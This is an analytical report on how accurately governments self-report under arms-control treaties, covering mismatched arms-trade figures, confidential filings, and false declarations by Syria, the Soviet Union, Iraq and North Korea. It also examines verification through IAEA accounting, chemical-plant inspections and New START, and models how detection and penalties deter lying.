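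Timing is one plausible explanation. If the United States counted a tank when it handed over ownership and Greece counted it on arrival, the American figure would be higher at first. When a NATO ally and the United States gave different numbers, the ally almost always reported fewer weapons, which is consistent with this explanation. If timing was the cause, the missing 145 tanks should have appeared in later Greek reports. The two governments might also have defined a transfer differently. SIPRI thought different procedures were the most likely cause of a similar gap between the United States, which reported 109 missiles and launchers, and Japan, which reported 76.

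The United States and Greece could report the same numbers when they had a common method of counting. Both reported that the United States had passed 72 howitzers to Greece under arrangements linked to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That treaty limited each country's heavy weapons, and NATO members handed surplus ones to their allies. SIPRI found that the two countries' reports of these transfers generally agreed, while their reports of other deals between them did not.

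When two reports conflict, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is, but other sources sometimes can. SIPRI found that the United States had reported delivering 20 F-16 aircraft to Egypt in 2013, although public sources showed that only 8 of the 20 ordered had arrived. The United States also left out several patrol aircraft delivered to India, while listing the missiles for them. All the missing American transfers had appeared elsewhere, including in Pentagon and State Department publications, so concealment is an unlikely motive. Ireland made a different kind of error, listing six machine guns in the battle tank category.

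Some discrepancies come from the method a government chooses. The United Kingdom reported exporting 8 Typhoon aircraft in 2014, although the manufacturer said it had delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government explained that it reports an annual average based on licences that last several years. The figure of 8 is therefore correct by that method, but few readers would expect an average instead of the number delivered that year.

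The Arms Trade Treaty creates this problem in its reports by letting states give either authorised or actual transfers. Germany pointed out in its 2024 report that its licences set maximum quantities and can run for more than a year, so an authorised figure can be well above what arrives. According to Stohl and Bramlett, 17 of the 35 states that publicly reported small-arms exports for 2024 used actual figures throughout and 10 used authorised ones. Of the 44 that reported small-arms imports, 27 used actual figures and 8 authorised ones.

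Those numbers give a rough estimate of how often exporters' and importers' reports can be compared. If exporters and importers paired up at random, both would use actual figures in 17/35 × 27/44, or about 30 percent, of cases, and both would use authorised figures in 10/35 × 8/44, or about 5 percent. In the other roughly two-thirds of pairs, the two sides would not consistently measure the same thing, even if both filled in their forms perfectly. Treating every mismatch as a mistake would therefore greatly exaggerate how often states make mistakes. Requiring everyone to report actual transfers would remove much of the difference, although some governments may have good records only of the licences they issue.

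### Reports the public cannot read

Outsiders can make these comparisons only when both reports are public. According to Nijs, the share of arms trade reports that governments keep from the public rose from 8 percent for 2015 to 35 percent for 2020, and was 30 percent for 2025. About 49 of the 70 reports filed for 2025 were public, and they came from 43 percent of the parties that had to report. The chance that two parties picked at random from those required to report both filed a public report is about 18 percent.

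Biological reports are much more often closed to the public. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* counted 104 reports for 2023, of which only 31 were public. Other governments can read all of them, but few do so systematically, so keeping the reports from researchers excludes some of the people most likely to notice an error.

Governments have some reasonable grounds for keeping reports confidential. In a survey covered by the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), states cited security, sensitive information and obligations under other agreements. Some said they had filed privately by mistake. Experts on biological reports likewise thought that some governments might not know their reports were closed, or had restricted them years ago and never reconsidered.

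Much of the secrecy seems to protect little. By August 2025, 42 states had filed at least one private arms trade report, and about 95 percent of them had also reported publicly, either under the treaty or to the UN Register. Nineteen had sent the Register a public report in the same year that they filed a private one under the treaty. The private reports may still have held secrets, since their contents may differ from the public ones, but the overlap suggests that many governments could publish more without much harm.

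One remedy would be to let states restrict part of a report. Finland did this in its report for 2023, publishing its exports and keeping its imports private. Several delegations proposed something similar for biological reports, so that a government with one sensitive entry would no longer have to restrict the whole report.

### Longer forms or more reports

Better forms could fill some of the gaps, but a form that takes longer to complete may put states off filing. The experts interviewed about biological reports repeatedly raised this problem. On this view, adding level 2 and 3 laboratories or private companies would do more harm than good if it drove away states that had only recently started to file.

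The opposing argument is that weak forms also discourage states from reporting. Officials find it hard to justify spending weeks on a report they think has little value, and some interviewees partly blamed that belief for low participation. More informative reports might also attract more readers.

Suppose the total information in the system is the number of reports multiplied by their average content. If a longer form added 20 percent to the content, the gain would disappear once a sixth of the states stopped filing, which is about 20 of the 117 that filed in 2025. The states most likely to stop are probably those with small staffs, and many of them may have little to declare, so the loss could be smaller than this estimate, though their neighbours would lose the reassurance of a nil return.

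Both sides are guessing about the size of the effect, since the biological forms have barely changed in three decades. The most promising proposals avoid the choice by replacing some questions instead of adding more. Several experts thought the sections on publications and outbreaks were largely redundant, because anyone can search for scientific papers and outbreak reports online. Descriptions of research programmes, including those at lower containment levels, could replace those sections. A few publications are hard to find elsewhere, so there is a case for keeping part of the publications section.

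States would find it difficult to agree on what to add. Russia has proposed adding animal vaccine plants and military biological work that a state carries out abroad. Some interviewees saw merit in these ideas, but several thought they were politically motivated and feared that reporting work abroad would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific aid. Any formal change would also probably need the agreement of every party.

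Optional questions are another compromise, because states that want to say more can do so and the others can still file. The arms trade template has such questions, but the answers are patchy. Of the 35 states that publicly reported small-arms exports for 2024, 20 described the weapons in at least one category, 13 added comments and 9 gave a country of origin. A reader can't assume that an empty optional box means there was nothing to put in it.

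## Deliberately false declarations and how they came to light

Governments have sometimes filed declarations they knew to be false. Syria's account of its chemical weapons is the best documented case. Inspectors questioned it for more than ten years while the government that wrote it held power, and gained access to that government's sites and files after it fell.

The Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea also misled other governments about banned weapons or materials. Outsiders usually had good reason to doubt them well before they could establish the truth, and a fuller account tended to come only after a lost war or the fall of a government.

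### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States had threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to declare its chemical weapons and give them up. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and 26 locations linked to the programme.

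By mid-2014 foreign ships had carried the declared chemicals out of Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later confirmed that all of them and all 27 facilities had been destroyed, as it recorded in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria therefore gave up a large arsenal under a false declaration, but destroying what it had declared didn't test whether the declaration was complete.

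In 2014, a team of OPCW specialists began to examine whether Syria had declared its full chemical weapons program. They interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared the answers. Syria soon admitted to a plant for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans, and it amended its declaration about 20 times over the following decade. Each amendment showed that the previous version had left something out.

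The specialists raised 26 issues and resolved 7. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The agency reported every month, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) forwarded the agency's 129th report to the Security Council six months before Assad fell. Inspectors had not found a hidden stockpile, but they had told governments for years that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete.

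### Why inspectors could not force a true account

Inspectors can show that a declaration is wrong, but only the state can correct it. The OPCW's head reminded members in November 2025 that the treaty gives the declaring state and the agency separate roles. After inspectors found undeclared bombs in 2026, Syria still had to declare them before the agency could verify their destruction.

Inspectors also depended on Assad's government for visas, escorts, documents and witnesses. From 2021 it refused a visa to one of the team's leading experts, and consultations stalled. An official who wanted to hide something could answer one question with a partial admission and leave the next unanswered for years.

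Pressure from other governments achieved little. In July 2020 the agency's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities used for three attacks in March 2017 and to resolve every open issue about its declaration. Syria did neither. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty in April 2021, but Assad's government still did not produce a full account.

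Some of the gaps could have been honest mistakes, since Syria was fighting a civil war, territory changed hands, and officials may have lost records. But it is hard to believe that all of them were. Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the Syrian government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after it had supposedly given up its arsenal. Either it had kept some sarin or its ingredients, which would make the original declaration false, or it had made more in secret, which would make the later assurances false.

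Russia, which had backed Assad, told the Security Council in September 2026 that OPCW staff had politicised the issue for more than ten years and dragged it out to apply pressure. The 2026 discoveries are strong evidence against this view, because inspectors had been asking about undeclared munitions and then found some, but the discoveries do not prove that all 19 open questions were well founded.

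### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited in OPCW inspectors, who began work in March 2025. They had information suggesting that more than 100 locations besides the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

If all of those locations proved relevant, the 2013 declaration would have covered only about a fifth of the programme's sites. The true share is probably higher. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might be declarable. If about a fifth of all the suspect locations were declarable, Syria would have declared a little over half of its sites. This estimate is rough because inspectors may have started with the most promising locations and had not finished analysing what they found.

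Samples taken in August 2025 from buried, decaying barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples in January 2026 contained a second one. The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents that January and three more in March, which held over 7,500 pages. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons experts. The regional war then forced them out of the country from mid-March until security improved.

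In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations in the coastal and central areas. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. By then the new government had supported 32 visits by inspectors and given them more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Flatoff.

Syria amended its declaration that same month. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to a later briefing by Nakamitsu recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 bombs. This was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions the agency had verified since 2014.

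The 42 bombs were empty, so their discovery does not show that Syria still held a large stock of filled weapons. But the treaty's third category of chemical weapons covers unfilled munitions and related equipment, so Syria was required to declare them. They are important evidence for that reason, and because they have little use except to deliver chemicals.

The search continued into the autumn. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, quotes the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that a team had identified suspected production or delivery equipment in early November. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, and the new government has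 an interest in advertising its cooperation and its predecessor's guilt, but the OPCW's own inspections support the main findings.

Even a willing government may be unable to give a complete account. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

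### Syria's hidden reactor

Assad's government also hid a nuclear reactor that it was building in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor and should have declared to the IAEA. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, and Syria insisted that it was a conventional military building.

Davenport (2026) recounts in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* how the government obstructed the investigation and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations. As with its chemical declaration, Syria did not confess after the official finding.

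The case reopened in 2024, before Assad fell, when inspectors sampled three locations thought to be linked to the reactor and found natural uranium particles at one of them. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the particles came from human activity. The new government promised unrestricted access in 2025, and in July 2026 it told the IAEA about an undeclared storage site. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said Israel had been closely monitoring a place where Assad's government had stored nuclear material, so Israel appears to have known about the site already.

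*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including fuel rods. At Deir al-Zor, they uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA then reported that Syria's former authorities had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a storage site.

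A paperwork mistake cannot plausibly explain that omission. In September 2026, 19 years after the bombing, the IAEA's board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach (Al-Monitor, 2026). The origin of the uranium is still unresolved, and Britain asked for further information about it in a statement to the board (Farrey, 2026).

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work behind pharmaceutical research. Tens of thousands of people took part, and the programme worked on germs such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The country's annual reports under the treaty, which began in 1987, did not acknowledge any of this.

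Outsiders got an early clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found their account credible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Their study appeared in 1994, two years after President Boris Yeltsin had publicly attributed the outbreak to the military.

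In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could explain what the institutes were for and how their work fitted together, which satellite images of laboratory buildings could not show. American and British experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991, but their hosts limited what they could see.

Russia's report for 1992 acknowledged that an offensive biological weapons programme had existed from the 1940s until that year. The admission was a remarkable change, but it covered only research and development and left out stockpiles. American scientists later found living anthrax spores on an island in the Aral Sea, where former officials said the Soviet military had buried its stocks in 1988.

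Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 on visits to settle the remaining doubts. Western experts saw some civilian sites but never the main military laboratories, and the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s. The US government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The partial admission came seventeen years after the treaty entered into force, and the rest of the account is still disputed.

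### Iraq's declarations

Iraq had much less freedom to obstruct inspectors because it had just lost the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire terms required it to declare its banned weapons within 15 days and gave inspectors broad rights of access. Iraq's declarations that April acknowledged chemical weapons and missiles but no nuclear or biological weapons programme.

Iraq abandoned its account of its nuclear activities in less than three months. In June, inspectors guided by foreign intelligence pursued a convoy of trucks and photographed equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In early July, Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects. In September, inspectors seized documents on weapons design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to give up the documents.

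Iraq concealed its biological weapons for more than four years. UN inspectors built their case largely from purchase records. Foreign suppliers confirmed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons.

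The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials led inspectors to a chicken farm containing more than half a million pages of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Iraq also admitted that in 1990 it had planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring.

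Iraq's later history shows that a government that has lied before may still tell the truth. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, maintaining that it no longer had banned weapons. The United States and Britain rejected this and invaded in March 2003, but American investigators found no stockpiles. Iraq's earlier statements had been false and its records were poor, but it was right on this central point. Kamel himself had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

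### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea told the IAEA in its initial report in May 1992 that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. A bomb needs several kilograms. Inspectors took swipe samples at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant, where workers separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and laboratories found a mixture in them that did not fit this account.

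The test relied on the decay of plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(*t*/14) − 1, or about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. A single separation would give all the samples the same age, so samples with several distinct ages must come from several separations.

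The laboratories found evidence of at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same work. American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden waste sites, and inspecting them could have settled the matter. The IAEA asked to do so in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

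The agency established within a year that the declaration was wrong, but it never learned by how much. In 1994 North Korea removed the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its operating history. American estimates at the time suggested that North Korea had enough undeclared plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors could detect the contradiction by sampling, but they needed permission to investigate further to find the full amount.

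### A declaration that held up

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium from the weapons. It did not mention the bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in March 1993. The treaty required South Africa to account for the material, which it did, but not to disclose what the material had been used for.

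Inspectors still had to check whether the country had kept some uranium back, so they compared what had entered the enrichment plant with what had left it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, so 100 tonnes contains about 711 kilograms. All of it should reappear in the enriched product, the leftover material or known losses. If the leftover material holds 400 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5 percent measurement error amounts to 20 kilograms, about enough for a bomb, so measurement alone could not settle the question.

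The first calculations left an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors resolved it by studying years of operating records, speaking to staff and visiting sites that South Africa opened to them on request. By September 1993 they had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the inventory. This took about two years with a cooperative government, a modest programme and good records. Their finding does not prove that the inventory was complete, but a government hiding enough uranium for a bomb would have had to make thousands of pages of records agree with one another.

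### Comparing the routes to exposure

The table separates the point at which outsiders had firm grounds for doubt from the point at which they got a fuller account.

| False account | Firm grounds for doubt | Fuller account | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | 1989, defector | 1992, partial | Defector, Soviet collapse |
| Syrian reactor, from 2007 | 2007–2011, intelligence and IAEA inquiry | 2026 | Change of government |
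| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1991 | June 1991, intelligence and inspection | July 1991, more in 1995 | Lost war, documents, defector |
| Iraqi biological weapons, 1991 | Early 1995, purchase records | Mid-1995 | Purchase records, defector |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Within a year, sampling | None | None |
| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | 2014, inspections | 2026, still incomplete | Change of government |

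Sampling gave quick results that were hard to dispute when inspectors could reach the right place. It exposed North Korea's false figure within months and gave the first direct evidence in years of processed uranium in Syria. But inspectors need to know where to sample, and a trace of plutonium or nerve agent reveals little about how much there once was.

Documents can show amounts, dates and the purpose of the work. Suppliers' records of Iraq's growth medium purchases were especially useful because Iraq could not alter them. But governments usually control the most revealing files, and inspectors tend to get them late, as with the boxes from Damascus that arrived a year after Assad fell.

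Defectors were most valuable where a programme looked like ordinary civilian work. Pasechnik could explain the purpose of laboratories that would have looked harmless from outside. But defectors may exaggerate or lie to win protection. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and the United States used his account in its case for the 2003 war.

Intelligence agencies often knew where to look before inspectors did, as at Deir al-Zor and Yongbyon. But governments share only the intelligence that suits them, sometimes too late for inspectors to use, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying evidence. The same agencies were also badly wrong about Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

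War and changes of government did the most to open sites and archives. All five cases in which a fuller account emerged followed a lost war or the collapse of the government that had lied. North Korea experienced neither, and outsiders still don't know how much plutonium it had in 1992. The pattern is suggestive, but these events also brought sanctions, new leaders and foreign pressure, so it is hard to say which factor mattered most. Verification systems also can't rely on a war or a change of government to expose false declarations.

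Six false accounts from four countries are too few to rank the routes to exposure with any confidence, especially since several routes usually contributed. The cases do show that a government can maintain a false declaration for more than a decade while inspectors openly doubt it. South Africa's case shows that inspectors can confirm a sensitive declaration when the government cooperates.

These cases include only the lies that someone exposed, so they cannot show how common lying is, and they probably make exposure look faster than it is. If each false declaration had a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, about 60 percent would still be hidden after ten years, and most of the recent ones would be missing from any table like this one.

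## What inspections, outside data and penalties did for truthfulness

Inspectors exposed some of those false declarations, but governments also build verification systems to discourage lying. An official who expects somebody to check a figure has a reason to report it accurately. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the lies governments decided not to tell. The best clues are each system's chance of catching a false report, what a liar would lose, and a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India.

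### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors start with something like a bank balance. A plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium it held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out. About once a year the operator measures everything on site. The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

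Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290. It should have 510 kilograms but measures only 507, a shortfall of 3. Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a plant that had lost nothing would still show a shortfall of 3 kilograms or more about one time in 15. A shortfall of 8 kilograms, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb, would almost never happen by chance. But at a plant ten times as large, measurement error could hide a bomb's worth of material, as it could have in South Africa.

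The sum also assumes that the operator measured honestly. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count the containers and measure a random sample themselves. If an operator has secretly emptied 4 of 200 canisters that held 2 kilograms each, inspectors who pick 50 canisters have a 150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197, or about 31 percent, chance of missing all four. They would catch the theft 69 percent of the time, or 94 percent if they picked 100.

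The operator could instead take 40 grams from every canister. Any sample would then include canisters with missing material, but a quick instrument could easily miss a 2 percent shortfall. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few.

Seals and cameras save International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit, since the last measurement should still hold if a seal is unbroken. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

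Verification depends on access. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law in July 2025, after military strikes on its nuclear sites. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, but it told its board that by June 2026 it had been unable to verify about 440 kilograms of Iran's stock for a year (IAEA 2026). It had asked Iran for a special report on the material, but even a truthful report would now be harder to confirm because inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements.

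### The Additional Protocol

Accounting does little to reveal undeclared plants. To address this, in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* traces the protocol to the agency's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s.

The protocol requires a state to declare more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. This gives inspectors more entries to compare. If a country reports making 1,000 centrifuge tubes but its declared enrichment plant has used only 600, the country has to account for the other 400.

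Inspectors can also visit more places. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for tiny particles of uranium, measuring the share of uranium-235 in each. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 5 percent, particles enriched to 20 percent are evidence against its declaration, although they may have arrived on imported equipment.

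This kind of access led inspectors to man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, the head of the IAEA told its board in 2025. Iran had been applying the protocol voluntarily and stopped in February 2021.

The agency's conclusions depend on how much each state allows it to check. The table is based on *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a summary of the agency's annual statement by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. It covers the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, which apply to all their nuclear material.

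| Additional Protocol in force? | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | All nuclear material is in peaceful use |
| Yes | 63 | Declared material is in peaceful use; work on possible undeclared material continues |
| No | 32 | Declared material is in peaceful use |
| No | 1 (Iran) | As above, but only for facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect |
| No | 11 | No conclusion |

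The agency therefore gives its strongest assurance for 75 of these states, or 41 percent, the same number as a year earlier. The 63 states in the second row are not necessarily under suspicion. Ukraine did not get the broader conclusion because inspectors cannot reach some of its declared material, for reasons outside the country's control, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted.

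The 11 states in the last row have little or no nuclear material and still use an old agreement that excuses them from filing an initial report and from inspections. They are probably harmless, but the agency declines to say so without evidence, which is a good rule for any body that receives self-reports.

The protocol's effect on states' truthfulness is much harder to judge, because governments choose whether to join and one with a secret programme has good reason to stay out. The 75 states might have filed accurate declarations anyway. The protocol clearly improves the chance of detecting a false declaration, but no good comparison shows how many false declarations it prevented.

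### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies similar ideas to ordinary industry, which has far more sites, most of them much less dangerous. Its members declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and many other plants that make organic chemicals. They must declare each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. For the more sensitive chemicals, they must also declare in advance what they expect their plants to do.

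The OPCW picks inspection sites from countries' declarations, so a country that files late can delay inspections. The United States filed its first industry declaration in 2000, about three years late, largely because Congress had been slow to pass the law that required companies to provide the data. Meanwhile, inspectors were visiting plants in other countries.

In a routine inspection, the team arrives with a few days' notice or less. Managers describe the plant, and the inspectors then tour it, study production and shipping records and sometimes take samples. They look for signs of banned chemicals and check whether the plant's equipment and output match the declaration. Their report lists anything that needs further attention, and the government replies or amends its declaration.

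Many of the faults are mundane, such as a plant listing the wrong production range or reporting a chemical under the wrong heading. Some inspection teams have reached a site and found that it did not belong on the list. The agency also compares exporters' and importers' reports of trade in listed chemicals, and the figures often disagree for the same sorts of reasons as in the arms trade. These corrections improve accuracy, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone lied.

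In the years just before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were subject to inspection. An average site therefore had about a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year. The chance was higher for plants with more dangerous chemicals and lower for the many general chemical plants.

Any member that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. No government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. Members may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. If nobody uses this power, it probably does little to make a lying government fear exposure.

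### New START

The treaty between the United States and Russia covered only two countries and a narrow subject, so its checks could be much more detailed. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads. Each also notified the other whenever something changed, such as a missile moving to another base. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so inspectors could match the one in front of them to an entry in the database.

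Notifications also made satellite monitoring more effective. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, so American satellites could watch for it. A missile that appeared without a notification would have been evidence of a violation.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. Like operators who use the IAEA's electronic mailboxes, the hosts had to commit to their figures before knowing what would be checked.

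If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, inspecting ten missiles at random would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10 percent. The inspections were therefore good at catching cheating large enough to matter militarily, but poor at catching a handful of extra warheads.

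In 2011 the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* reported that by early 2019 the two countries had carried out 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications, about six a day.

Verification under New START broke down in stages. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 but kept exchanging data. In spring 2022, after two years without inspections of each other's bases, Russia still declared 1,474 deployed warheads and the United States 1,515, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Russia stopped sending notifications in early 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. State Department (2025) also accused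 Russia of blocking inspections and refusing to convene the treaty's consultative commission from 2022.

Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty supplied that number for each deployed weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The State Department could not certify that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over at times, but it was confident that there had been no large breach. American officials still had a fair idea of Russia's overall forces from satellites and other intelligence, but they could no longer settle doubts about small breaches.

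The two governments also lost the commission where they could raise such doubts privately. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, called it "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026).

### When honesty pays

A simple calculation connects the chance of detection to the size of the penalty. Suppose a government gains *g* from a false declaration if nobody finds out. Inspectors catch it with probability *p*. It then loses the gain and also pays a penalty *F*. The expected payoff from lying is

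(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

An honest declaration has a payoff of zero on the same scale. Honesty is the better choice when the expression is below zero, which rearranges to

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

If hiding a plant is worth 20 million dollars and exposure brings a penalty of 80 million, lying is profitable on average only when the chance of detection is below 20/100, or 20 percent. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the liar expects to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 million dollars. At 30 percent, the liar expects to lose 10 million.

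If *F* is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, because a liar who only has to give back what they gained can still expect to gain from lying unless detection is certain.

The chemical inspections show how hard this condition can be to meet. Suppose a declared site has a 5 percent chance of being inspected each year, and an inspection has an even chance of exposing a false entry. The annual chance of detection is 2.5 percent, so the penalty would have to be 39 times the gain to deter the lie. Over ten years the chance of detection rises to about 22 percent, and a penalty of about 3.5 times the gain would be enough. A low rate of inspection can therefore deter a lie that a government must keep up for years much better than one that brings a quick gain.

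Deterrence depends on how likely a lie is to be punished, and detection is only part of that. If other governments act on one exposed lie in four, the detection threshold in the example rises from 20 to 80 percent. Inspectors doubted Syria's chemical declaration within a year, but its government faced few consequences for a long time. A greater willingness to act on the inspectors' findings would probably have changed more than better inspections.

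The gain *g* also depends on how severely other rules punish the conduct that an honest report would reveal. If admitting to a banned plant brings sanctions, *g* includes avoiding them. Raising the penalty for the violation but not the penalty for the false report therefore makes lying more attractive. Lawmakers can easily miss this because a tougher sanction seems to strengthen the system.

The formula is most useful for ordinary temptations, such as leaving an awkward site out of a declaration. Governments do not decide what to declare by solving an inequality, and nobody can estimate well what a secret weapon is worth to a frightened leader. If *g* is enormous, no plausible *F* will deter concealment, and inspections then mainly warn other countries.

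### Correcting mistakes without punishment

Penalties can also fall on honest governments, since many faulty reports come from confusion or poor records. With the same 20 million gain and 80 million penalty, and a 25 percent chance of detection, lying has an expected payoff of −5 million, which is worse than the zero payoff from honesty. But if one honest government in ten makes a mistake that inspectors wrongly treat as a lie, honesty has an expected payoff of −8 million, and lying becomes the better choice.

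Punishing every error discourages corrections too. An official who discovers a mistake in last year's declaration can stay silent, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 80 = 20 million, or report it and pay 80 million for certain. If corrections carry no penalty, the reports get better and inspectors can spend their time on discrepancies that nobody has explained. The nuclear and chemical agencies treat routine errors in roughly this way.

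Critics object that letting governments correct declarations without penalty rewards delay. A government can file a false declaration, wait for inspectors to find a problem, admit only what they found, and wait again. For such a government *F* is zero, and the honesty condition fails. France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that concerns about Iran had gone unresolved for more than six years before the IAEA's board found it in breach.

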